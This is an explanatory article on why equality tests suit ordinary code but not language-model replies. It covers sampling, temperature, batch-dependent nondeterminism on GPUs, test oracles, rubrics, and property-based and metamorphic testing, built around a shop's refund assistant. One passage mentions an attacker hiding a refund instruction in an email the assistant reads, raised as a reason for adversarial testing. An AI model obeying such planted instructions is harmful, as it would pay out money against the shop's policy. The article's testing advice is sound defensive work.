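# How testing AI outputs differs from testing for equality: rubrics, acceptable variance and security under attack

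## What an equality test checks, and what an AI system returns

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether the results are correct. In the most common automated form, a programmer writes down the right answer in advance, and the test passes only if the program's output is identical to it. These equality tests work well for a tax calculation or a date converter, but much less well for a large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, and the wording can change from one run to the next. People who test applications of language models therefore also score replies against written criteria, measure how much results vary when they repeat a test, and attack the system to see whether it misbehaves.

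### Testing by equality

Suppose an online shop refunds the full price of an order for 30 days after purchase, and nothing after that. Three lines of Python hold the rule and a test of it:

```python
def refund_amount(price, days_since_purchase):
    return price if days_since_purchase <= 30 else 0
assert refund_amount(80, 12) == 80
```

The third line runs the function on an $80 order from 12 days ago and compares the result with 80. The word `assert` marks an assertion, a statement that a condition holds. If the condition is false, the program stops with an error and the test fails.

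The inputs (80 and 12) and the expected result (80) make up a test case. SEBoK's *Test Cases (glossary)* (2025), part of an online systems engineering reference, quotes the engineering body IEEE's definition of a test case as a set of "test inputs, execution conditions, and expected results" with a particular objective. Execution conditions hardly matter for a function this small, but they do in larger systems. *Test case*, a glossary entry from the software-testing company imbus, includes existing data, hardware and the software under test among these conditions. A careful tester would add cases for day 30 and day 31, because typing `<` instead of `<=` makes the function wrong only on day 30.

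Rerunning an existing test case takes almost no effort, so developers rerun their old cases after every change to check whether it broke something that used to work. A test used this way is called a regression test. If a colleague adds a rule about gift cards next month and it changes the refund for the 12-day order to 0, the old assertion fails within seconds.

All this rests on four assumptions, which programmers seldom spell out because ordinary code mostly satisfies them:

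- The output repeats. The same input gives the same result, so a different result means that something in the program changed.
- One value is right. For the 12-day order that value is 80, and 79 is simply wrong.
- Someone knows that value before the test runs, here by reading the refund policy.
- The test inputs resemble the inputs that matter. A pass on day 12 is good evidence about day 17, because the function treats every day up to 30 alike.

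Ordinary software sometimes gives different results from one run to the next. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points to programs that run several tasks at once or rely on outside services. Engineers can usually control that variation by synchronising the tasks or retrying a failed request, but in a language model the variation comes from the way the program generates text.

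### How a language model produces a reply

A language model processes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token it could add next. The software turns those scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At that average, a reply of 90 characters takes about 25 draws.

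Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draws are. The software divides each score *s* by the temperature *T* before it converts scores into probabilities:

*p*(token) = exp(*s*/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*s*/*T*) over all tokens

A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores and a high one squeezes them. Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, teaching material from a database company, works this through for a choice among three words:

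| Temperature | spaceman | toy | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Dividing every score by the same number keeps the words in the same ranking but changes how often the less likely ones come up. By these figures, two separate runs would pick the same word about 51% of the time at temperature 1 and about 77% of the time at 0.5. The model also computes each new set of scores from text that includes the tokens already drawn, so one different word near the start can change the rest of the reply.

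At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so providers instead take the most probable token every time. This should make outputs repeatable, and the AI company Cohere states in its documentation that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". Anthropic, however, warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs from its models at 0, and Google Cloud calls such responses from its models "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. The remaining differences come from hardware and from the way providers process requests together.

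Developers can no longer set the temperature on many current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the setting unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells them to omit it. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting, according to a blog post by the developer Schmalbach on Google's own migration guide. This is perhaps the worst behaviour for a tester, because a request for temperature 0 has no effect but returns no error. Reasoning also adds random draws. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden reasoning tokens for a response, so even a one-line answer can follow a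 very long chain of draws.

The prompt is the text that goes into the model, which can be a question, an instruction or the whole conversation so far. Most applications also supply a system prompt, which the University of Virginia describes as a hidden prompt that sets the rules for the entire conversation, such as tone, role or safety constraints.

A model cannot issue a refund by writing text alone, so the application gives it a list of tools, which are pieces of functionality such as looking up an order. The model can respond with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with in a structured format. OpenAI's *Function calling*, which lists issuing refunds among its examples, describes the sequence. The application sends the prompt and the list of tools, and the model returns a tool call. The application runs the corresponding code and sends back the result,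 and the model then writes its reply or calls another tool. The model only requests the refund and the application's code issues it, so the developer can limit what can go wrong. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in values that the application already has. If the code holds the order number, the refund tool should not take it as an argument, so that the model cannot supply the wrong one.

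### One question, three replies

The shop from the first example now puts an assistant on its website. A language model answers customers' questions about refunds, a system prompt states the policy (refunds within 30 days of purchase), and a refund tool pays the money back. The system under test consists of the model, its prompt and settings, the tools and the surrounding code. A change to any of them can change the replies.

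A customer writes, "I bought headphones from you 40 days ago. Can I get a refund?" The right answer is no. Here are three replies the assistant might give.

- Reply A: "No, I'm sorry. We refund orders within 30 days of purchase, and yours is 40 days old."
- Reply B: "Unfortunately your order is ten days past our refund deadline, so I can't return your money."
- Reply C: "Yes, you can. We refund orders within 30 days of delivery, and yours arrived less than a month ago."

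A and B are both correct. C is just as fluent but gets the limit wrong. The headphones may well have arrived less than a month ago, but under the policy the limit runs from the date of purchase, not delivery.

Suppose the tester stored reply A as the expected value, wrote a second test for the keyword "30 days", and then asked a colleague to read all three replies with the policy and the order record open.

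| | Equality test | Keyword test | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A (correct) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reply B (correct) | fail | fail | pass |
| Reply C (wrong) | fail | pass | fail |

The equality test fails both a good reply and a harmful one. It passes A only because A matches the stored text exactly, including punctuation. If A had opened with "Sorry, no", all three replies would have failed. *Why green tests stopped meaning shipped*, a post on Fullscript's engineering blog, gives a similar example with three summaries of a revenue report. One is accurate, one is vague and one names the wrong region, and a comparison with the source text rejects all three.

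The keyword test does worse, because it wrongly fails B and wrongly passes C. Requiring the word "purchase" as well would catch C, but B would still fail, and each such patch fits only the replies that somebody has already seen. Counting shared words doesn't solve the problem either. Reply A contains 16 different words, of which C repeats nine and B only three, so the wrong answer counts as a much closer match. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that an answer with low overlap can still be good, while one with high overlap can copy the reference and miss what the user asked for.

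Only the human reading sorts the replies correctly, but it takes a person's time on every reply. The reader also needs the policy at hand, because nothing in C's tone reveals its error. A second reader might hesitate over B, which is correct but doesn't tell the customer what the limit is. The shop has to decide whether such a reply is good enough, which an equality test doesn't require.

Equality tests are still useful inside such a system. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) holds that strict deterministic assertions are nearly impossible because language models tend to invent facts, reason badly and react to context. That is about right for the wording of replies but goes too far for the application as a whole. Raschka notes that exact matching still works where an answer has one standard form, such as a label or a known identifier, and Ma and colleagues would keep conventional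 tests for the ordinary code around the model. If the refund tool calls `refund_amount` to calculate the refund, the three-line test from the start of this section is still the right test for that function.

### Three questions in place of one

For the replies themselves, each of the four assumptions fails, and testers have come to ask three questions in place of "is it identical?".

An equality test assumes that one value is right and that someone knows it beforehand. When that assumption fails, the tester has to ask whether the output is good enough. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital" as two sentences that carry the same information but fail a string comparison. The paper adds that much of what users expect of a good answer is implicit, and that a short reply may be ideal in one setting and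 too thin in another. The tester cannot store the right text in advance but can write down what a right text must do. In the headphones example, it must refuse the refund, give a true reason and promise nothing that the policy rules out. A list of such criteria is a rubric. A and B meet this one, but C does not.

An equality test assumes that the output repeats, but an AI system's output can vary between runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to a flaky test, which passes on one run and fails on the next although nobody has changed the system. A single pass therefore proves little, and testers need to check whether the results of many runs stay within a tolerance. If the assistant gives reply A on 199 runs and reply C on one, the shop needs to have decided beforehand whether one wrong promise in 200 is acceptable.

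Regression testing also changes, from checking that the output is the same as before to checking that the behaviour is still as good. Ma and colleagues give the example of a code-writing model that receives 100 descriptions of a function, all with the same meaning, and should produce working code for at least 95% of them, in whatever style. Similarly, Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* has developers check that outputs are still safe and of high quality after any change of prompt or model. When Commey added some generic rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5, a small open model, the number of answers that passed his checks on content and citations fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but thirty cases on one small model cannot show how common such drops are.

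Equality tests assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs that matter. `refund_amount` takes only two numbers, but the assistant accepts anything a customer can type. Some unexpected inputs are innocent, since Commey observes that users phrase requests in unexpected ways and use systems for unplanned purposes. He recommends drawing test inputs from real traffic, but that fails against an attacker who wants a refund the policy forbids. The attacker looks for inputs the tester left out, and may hide an instruction to pay in an email that the assistant will read. Past traffic may contain nothing like it, so to test whether the system stays safe under attack, the tester also has to search for such inputs as an attacker would.

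## Why the same input can give different outputs

Suppose the shop's tester sends the headphones question twice and gets reply A, then reply B. Four things could explain the difference. The software may have randomly picked different tokens, the model may have received different material alongside the question, the provider may have changed the model, or the server may have done its calculations in a different order. Each cause has its own remedy, and the tester can't tell from the two replies which remedy is needed.

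### Draws, context and versions

The random draws are deliberate. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent much like the shop's. At temperature 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, a 20.2% chance of escalating the case, a 14.2% chance of asking a clarifying question and a 1.9% chance of denying the request. A different draw sends the agent to another tool, and the agent continues from that tool's result.

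Computers make these draws with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed and probabilities produce the same tokens. A tester who can set the seed can repeat a run without turning off the randomness.

The context, which is everything the model reads before it replies, can also change between runs, and setting a seed does not prevent this. Besides the customer's message, the context may include today's date, the order record and the result of a tool call. An order that is 29 days old on Monday is 31 days old on Wednesday, so the same question from the same customer should get a different answer. Hydari and Iqbal advise testers to freeze such material, for instance by replaying recorded tool results instead of querying the live database.

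Providers can also change a model, or the software and hardware that run it, without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has been changed, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in their averages. They found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints of the provider Fireworks, about 2.2 per endpoint per year. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software, and it works only on endpoints that return token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

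With the draws, the context and the version all fixed, one cause of variation remains, and it operates even at temperature 0.

### How a busy server changes a sum

Computers do most of a model's arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose the format keeps three. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which the computer has to round back to 1230. Now let it add 1230, 4, 4 and 4 in two ways:

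- One after another: 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and so does each further addition. The result is 1230.
- In two pairs: 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and 4 + 4 is 8. Then 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

The exact sum is 1242. Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that grouping doesn't change the result, but floating-point addition is not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme case in which a program shuffled the same eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up each time and got 102 different totals.

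A model computes the score of every token from an enormous number of such sums. On a graphics processor (GPU), small programs called kernels do the adding. To keep the hardware busy, the server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the kernels group their sums. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a kernel that has two processor cores and must add four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for one request:

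1. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the work. One core computes *a* + *b*, the other *c* + *d*, and the kernel adds the two partial sums.
2. If four requests arrive together, there is enough work to give each core whole requests. A single core then adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in turn.

The customer's numbers are the same in both cases, but their total can differ in its last digits because three other people sent requests at the same moment.

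Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences mainly to the load on the server, which changes the batch size and which users can't see or control. Many people think the cause is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order in which numbers are added. The company argues that this is mostly wrong. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times returns the same result every time, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same replies. The company's remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result whatever the size of the batch.

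This account has exceptions. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran one prompt alone on an NVIDIA H100 and still got different texts until they switched off one of NVIDIA's default routines. At the 280th token, one token's score had dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, and a competing token had overtaken it. The number format, bfloat16, can only hold multiples of 0.125 in that range, so the smallest possible change was enough to switch the token.

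A change that small usually has no effect, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others. When two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order, and the two replies diverge from that token on. This can alter the model's actions as well as its wording. When Qi and colleagues changed only the shape of the batch, two of 188 requests for a tool call produced a different call.

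### A thousand replies at temperature 0

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. The 1,000 replies included 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The other differences came from later points where the replies diverged, and seven two-way divergences are enough to produce 80 texts.

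If a tester had stored the most common reply as the expected value, an equality test would have passed for 78 of the 1,000 replies and failed for the rest. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they must use one grouping everywhere, even where another would be faster. On a smaller model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. On a shared server, the slowdown also affects other people's requests. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs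 determinism can push its whole batch onto the slow kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

By November 2026, making outputs repeatable slowed responses much less than before. Qi and colleagues keep the ordinary fast kernels and pad the batch so that the protected request is always processed with the same tensor shapes. This increased response time by 5.4–6.9% on average, while the batch-invariant mode of the serving program vLLM more than doubled it. Their guarantee holds only when the batch size and GPU type are fixed, which a tester can usually arrange.

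### Where the tokens flip

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, predict the next token at 32,640 points in a set of texts, first with each text alone and then in a batch of 32. The model's top choice changed at 62 points, or 0.19%. As a control, they ran the texts alone a second time and found no changes, so batching caused the differences.

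All 62 flips occurred where the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart. If only those two tokens have any real probability, that is a split of 51.2% to 48.8% or closer. Such near-ties made up 4.3% of all points, and about one in 23 of them flipped.

The number of flips depends heavily on the number format. On one GPU, the researchers counted 320 flips with bfloat16 (two to three decimal digits of precision), 45 with float16 (about three) and none with float32 (about seven). Running a model in float32 is therefore another way to get repeatable output, but it takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

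A flip rate below 1% per token can still change many replies, because each reply has many tokens. The researchers trained a version of the model on school mathematics problems, and 53.8% of its answers, which averaged about 119 tokens, differed somewhere between running alone and running in a batch of 32. Training the model to favor its first choice more strongly reduced that share to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%, and the remaining flips occurred at gaps as wide as before.

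Their most awkward result for testers concerns the shapes of the tables of numbers (tensors) that the kernels process. They counted how often the batch altered the gap between the top two tokens at all, whether or not the order flipped:

| Texts in the batch | 256 tokens long | 288 tokens | 320 tokens | 384 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 56% | 54% | 54% | never |
| 16 | 55% | 56% | 54% | 54% | never |
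| 32 | 55% | 55% | never | never | never |

The effect disappears at 512 tokens, although the kernels weren't designed for that. A tester who used only texts of this length would conclude that the system always repeats its outputs, which would be false for shorter messages. These lengths are specific to one model on one type of GPU, so they aren't a reliable guide to other setups. The two researchers conclude that a published flip rate means little without the text length and batch size.

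The discussion so far concerns the top token, which determines the output at temperature 0. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities in *Beyond Reproducibility*, with 50 runs for each setting, using four open models on three NVIDIA GPUs and one Huawei processor. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied at all. The pattern was much the same for every model and processor.

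The formula that turns scores into probabilities makes a small change in score matter most when two tokens are nearly tied. With two tokens in contention, the probability of the first is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*g*)), where *g* is its score minus the other's. If *g* rises from 0 to 0.125, the probability rises from 50% to 53.1%. A token at 99% gains only about 0.1 percentage points from the same change. Server load therefore also affects sampling above temperature 0, even with a fixed seed, because the same random number can select a different token when the probabilities shift.

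### What happens with rented models

Most teams use a model hosted by a provider and can't choose its kernels. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 such commercial deployments, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model had to judge whether a blood glucose meter met a requirement, based on public documents, and return a label (such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied"), a reason and quotations. Suzuki sent 70 prompts, unchanged, five times each on two consecutive days.

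None of the 14 deployments repeated all its outputs, and 12 changed at least one label. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, varied in its full text on all 70 prompts and in its label on 11. Eight deployments rejected temperature 0, so some of the variation was ordinary sampling. Suzuki could observe the services only from outside and doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

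An open model on a self-hosted server, handling requests from eight senders at once, varied its text on 58 of the 70 prompts and its label on five when batch invariance was off. With batch invariance on and everything else the same, neither the text nor the labels varied, and the run took 18% longer.

### A perfectly repeatable model

Removing the variation in a language model's outputs would not be enough to make equality tests suitable. Suppose the shop runs its own model at temperature 0 with batch-invariant kernels, and keeps the version, the date and the order record fixed. The headphones question now gets exactly the same reply every time.

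The tester still needs an expected value. For `refund_amount` it was 80, which came from the refund policy. The tester could also write a correct reply from the policy, but the model would almost certainly word it differently, and the test would fail on every run. So the tester stores whatever the model returned the first time, which programmers call a snapshot.

A pass now shows only that the reply hasn't changed since the snapshot, so the reply could still be wrong. If the model's first answer was reply C, the test passes every day while the assistant offers refunds that the policy rules out. Suzuki, who built a fully repeatable pipeline for his medical documents, says that it can reproduce a wrong assessment exactly.

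The first update to the prompt makes the problem worse. The shop adds its rule about gift cards, and the reply to the headphones question changes from A to B. B is correct, but the test fails. It would also have failed if the reply had changed to C, so somebody has to read the new reply to find out whether it is correct.

When Suzuki moved his pipeline to a different model of GPU, with the same software and settings, 659 of 776 outputs changed but only 34 labels did. A text comparison would have flagged at least 625 assessments whose label had stayed the same. Some of those may have ended up with a worse reason or quotation, but a text comparison can't identify which ones.

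Repeatability also doesn't help with new inputs. If another customer writes "Headphones, 40 days old, money back?", the model receives different text, so the snapshot is no evidence of what it will answer.

An equality test can also pass when outputs vary. In a single day, Gemini 3.8 Flash, used through Google's own interface, changed its written comment on 14 of the 70 prompts but never changed a label, so a test that compared only labels would have passed all day. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, describes a similar case in which DeepSeek's R1 model received one problem twice and reached the same correct value by derivations that differed token by token.

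Equality tests don't work for the wording of replies, mainly because many wordings are correct. They still wouldn't work if the same input always gave the same output. Variation between runs is a separate problem, and it is serious when labels or tool calls change, as they did on up to 18 of 70 prompts in one of Suzuki's deployments. Testers have to measure it by repeating runs.

### What repeatability is good for

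Repeatability still has value. Thinking Machines Lab has good reasons for rejecting as "defeatism" the view that a little more nondeterminism hardly matters in a system that is already probabilistic.

Varying outputs make debugging harder. A customer may complain about a reply, but when the tester asks the same question, the model gives a different one without the fault. Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed seeds and deterministic runs for such cases. The tester can then change the prompt, a tool description or the model version one at a time and see which affects the output. In Suzuki's pipeline, any difference that appears after a change must come from that change, and a stored fingerprint of each stage's output shows where the difference began.

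Determinism also helps research. In reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to generate answers, and another adjusts the model according to how those answers score. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the two programs computed slightly different probabilities, and performance collapsed partway through training. When both computed identical numbers, training went smoothly. A statistical correction also prevented the collapse, but determinism removed its cause.

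In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against fixing a single output per prompt, because it hides what else a model might do. They argue that rare dangerous replies appear only when testers sample many times, and that models that look reliable on a standard prompt often fail when somebody rephrases it. They would rather keep the meaning of replies and the frequencies of different outcomes stable than the exact text, but they call exact repeatability extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits.

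Their objection is valid against testing only one output per prompt, but a repeatable system can still be tested on many. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed at temperatures above 0, so the same seed always gives the same reply, while a new seed can give a different one. The shop could ask the headphones question with 200 seeds, find the one reply that promises money, and replay it until someone works out why it happened.

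## Correctness without a single expected value

Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is right, which software testers call a test oracle. In the three-line refund test, the oracle is the comparison with 80. For replies A, B and C, it was a colleague consulting the refund policy. Comparison with a stored value has always been one oracle among several, though programmers use it so often that it can seem to be what testing means.

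*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. In a 1981 passage quoted by the testing blog DevelopSense, Howden wrote that an oracle might be a table, values worked out by hand, the results of a simulation or an informal description of the requirements. Output can be compared directly with the values in a table, but somebody has to read a requirements description and judge whether the output meets it.

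In 1982 Elaine Weyuker published a paper on what she called non-testable programs, those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which leaves testers with no known answer to compare the output with. The difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones became known as the oracle problem. Weyuker also pointed out that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72 has a bug.

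Barr and colleagues found 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles based on a formal specification and 245 with oracles derived from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 covered faults that can be recognised without a specification, such as crashes, and 56 covered ways to cope when no automatic oracle exists.

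### Many right answers, or one that nobody knows

The oracle problem covers two easily confused situations. The headphones question has many right answers, and anyone with the policy and the order record can recognise them.

Now suppose the shop gives a language model last year's 20,000 refund emails and asks how many mention a broken charger. Only one number is right, but nobody knows it. If somebody read all the emails and counted, an equality test would be ideal.

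When many answers are right, the tester has to describe what they have in common, for example in a rubric. When the answer is unknown, the tester needs indirect evidence, such as a second program's result or a known relation between two results. Some tasks need both, such as when the shop asks for a report on why customers return headphones. Many reports would be acceptable, but nobody can judge one without knowing the reasons.

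### Accepted outputs as a set

For an input *x*, let *G*(*x*) be the set of outputs that are really right and *A*(*x*) the set that the oracle accepts. The oracle can make two kinds of error:

- It wrongly admits an output that is in *A*(*x*) but not in *G*(*x*).
- It wrongly excludes an output that is in *G*(*x*) but not in *A*(*x*).

An equality test with the stored value *e* accepts only *e*, so *A*(*x*) = {*e*}. For `refund_amount(80, 12)`, the only right output is 80, so a test that stores 80 accepts every right output and no wrong ones. For the headphones question, *G*(*x*) contains reply A, reply B and a huge number of other wordings. A test that stores reply A accepts no wrong replies, but it rejects every right reply except A. If the tester stores reply C, which is wrong, the test accepts C and rejects every right reply.

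Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Neither property is much use alone, since an oracle that rejects every output is sound and one that accepts every output is complete. They note that, in general, an oracle can't be both.

The alternatives to testing for equality accept a larger set of outputs. That set includes more right outputs, but usually some wrong ones too, and if it is badly defined it can still exclude right ones.

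### Tolerances, formats and invariants

A numerical tolerance accepts every number within a fixed distance of the expected one. Suppose a customer asks how many euros they will get back for an $80 order, and the exchange rate is 0.875 euros to the dollar. The expected answer is €70, so a test with a 1% tolerance accepts anything from €69.30 to €70.70. It rejects an answer of €80 from an assistant that didn't convert the currency, but accepts €69.50 from one that deducted an invented 50-cent fee. If the exchange rate rises by 2% and nobody updates the test, the right answer becomes €71.40 and the test rejects it.

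A format check tests only the structure of the output. The shop might require every refund request to contain an existing order number and an amount written as a number. This check would reject "eighty dollars" in the amount field but accept a correctly formatted request to refund the 40-day-old headphones.

An invariant is a condition that must hold on every run, for instance that the assistant never requests a refund for an order more than 30 days old. This catches the refund request for the headphones. It misses reply C, which promises the customer money without calling the refund tool, because the invariant covers only the assistant's actions and not the text of its replies.

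Programmers often write invariants as assertions. Barr and colleagues trace assertions back to Alan Turing, who suggested that the developer write them and someone else check them.

### Properties tested on many inputs

An invariant still needs inputs to run on. In property-based testing, the tester states a property that should hold for a whole range of inputs, and a program generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For the refund function, the test could look like this:

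```python
from random import randint
for _ in range(1000):
    price, days = randint(1, 500), randint(0, 90)
    refund = refund_amount(price, days)
    assert 0 <= refund <= price
    assert days <= 30 or refund == 0
```

The test checks that a refund is never negative, never exceeds the price, and is zero after day 30. It doesn't specify the expected refund for any particular order. If a programmer typed 31 instead of 30 in the function, the test would almost certainly catch it, because a thousand draws from 91 possible days will nearly always include day 31.

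The test misses the error from the first section, in which `<` replaces `<=` and a customer on day 30 gets no refund. A refund of 0 is within the allowed range of 0 to the price, so both assertions hold. A function that never refunded anybody would pass too. The tester could add that the refund must equal the price through day 30, but then the properties would again accept only one result for each input, and the tester would have written the refund function a second time.

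To test the assistant, a script could fill message templates with different products and order ages above 30 days, and check that no run requests a refund. This test might reveal that the assistant requests a refund when a customer writes "I bought it exactly a month ago" and the month had 31 days. The test would miss an assistant that refuses everyone, so the shop needs a second property for orders that do qualify.

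### Relations between runs

In metamorphic testing, the tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Suppose a program calculates sines, and nobody has a table to check it against. For every *x*, sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*, so the tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong. If they agree, both may still be wrong, since a program that returned 0 for every input would pass.

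*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method as a way to get more out of tests that had already passed. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily check that a path is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*. The paper's faulty program gave a distance of 34 from *c* to *a*, and running it from *a* to *c* exposed the fault.

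The refund assistant should likewise give the same ruling when a customer rewords a question. The tester sends "I bought headphones from you 40 days ago. Can I get a refund?" and then "Headphones, 40 days old, money back?" If the assistant refuses the first and grants the second, one ruling must be wrong, and the tester can tell without consulting the policy. But the test still passes if the assistant makes reply C's mistake both times.

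A relation can also require the ruling to change. If 40 days becomes 12, the refusal should become an approval, so an assistant that always refuses or always approves will fail. An assistant that wrongly applies a 35-day limit still passes both tests.

A metamorphic test accepts or rejects outputs in pairs. It can reject a pair without showing which output is wrong, and an output that passes when paired with one output may fail when paired with another.

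*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports on about 560,000 metamorphic tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations. On average 18% of the tests failed, and for some relations up to 80% did. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. If that sample is typical, about 11% of the tests found a real fault. All three models are old, so this rate is weak evidence about current models.

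The false alarms probably matter more to testers today, because many of them come from language rather than from the models. A paraphrase can change the meaning of a question, and two different answers can both be acceptable. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool used for these tests, gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. According to *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), comparing numbers caused no false alarms, while 31% of the false alarms in question answering came from the similarity score used to compare answers. Repeating the tests didn't separate real faults from false alarms, since 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten repeats.

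The shop can avoid part of this trouble by comparing rulings (refund or no refund) instead of whole replies. The ruling may still vary between runs of the same question, and then a single pair proves little. For programs whose output varies, Barr and colleagues mention statistical versions of metamorphic testing, which compare results over many runs.

### A second implementation

When nobody knows the right answer, the tester can write a second program for the same task and compare the two programs' outputs. Barr and colleagues credit the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who called the second program a pseudo-oracle. With several versions, the tester can accept the answer most of them give.

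The shop already has a second implementation of its refund rule. For each test question, the tester can pass the price and the order's age to `refund_amount` and compare the result with the assistant's ruling. The function returns 0 for the headphones, so the comparison catches reply C. But if the shop's database has stored the delivery date in the purchase date field, the function and the assistant both use the wrong date and produce the same wrong refund, so the test passes.

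Agreement between programs therefore doesn't prove that an answer is correct. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) keeps a generated test only if a whole panel of accepted programs agrees on its answer, but treats the result only as agreement because the programs may share a defect. Agreement is stronger evidence when the programs are more independent. A program written separately by another team is a fairly strong check, while several programs written by the same language model are a weaker one because they are likely to share a misreading of the policy.

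### Closeness to a reference answer

Testers of language models often store a good reply and accept any other reply that is similar enough. To measure similarity, they use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings are supposed to get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions of two vectors *a* and *b* are:

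cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The result can range from −1 to 1, but for embeddings it usually lies between 0 and 1, according to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automated grading. The test passes if the similarity reaches a fixed threshold.

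This works for replies that miss the subject. If a customer asks about a refund and the assistant describes delivery times, the similarity to the stored answer should be low. It works much less well for a reply that is on the subject and wrong. Take three sentences:

- Stored answer: "Refunds are available within 30 days."
- Wrong answer: "Refunds are available after 30 days."
- Right answer: "You can get your money back up to day 30."

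The wrong answer changes one word in the stored answer and reverses the policy. Jaccard overlap, the simplest measure of similar wording, divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words across both. The wrong answer shares five of seven words with the stored one, an overlap of 0.71, while the right answer shares one of 15, or 0.07. The wrong answer therefore counts as the closer match, as with replies B and C.

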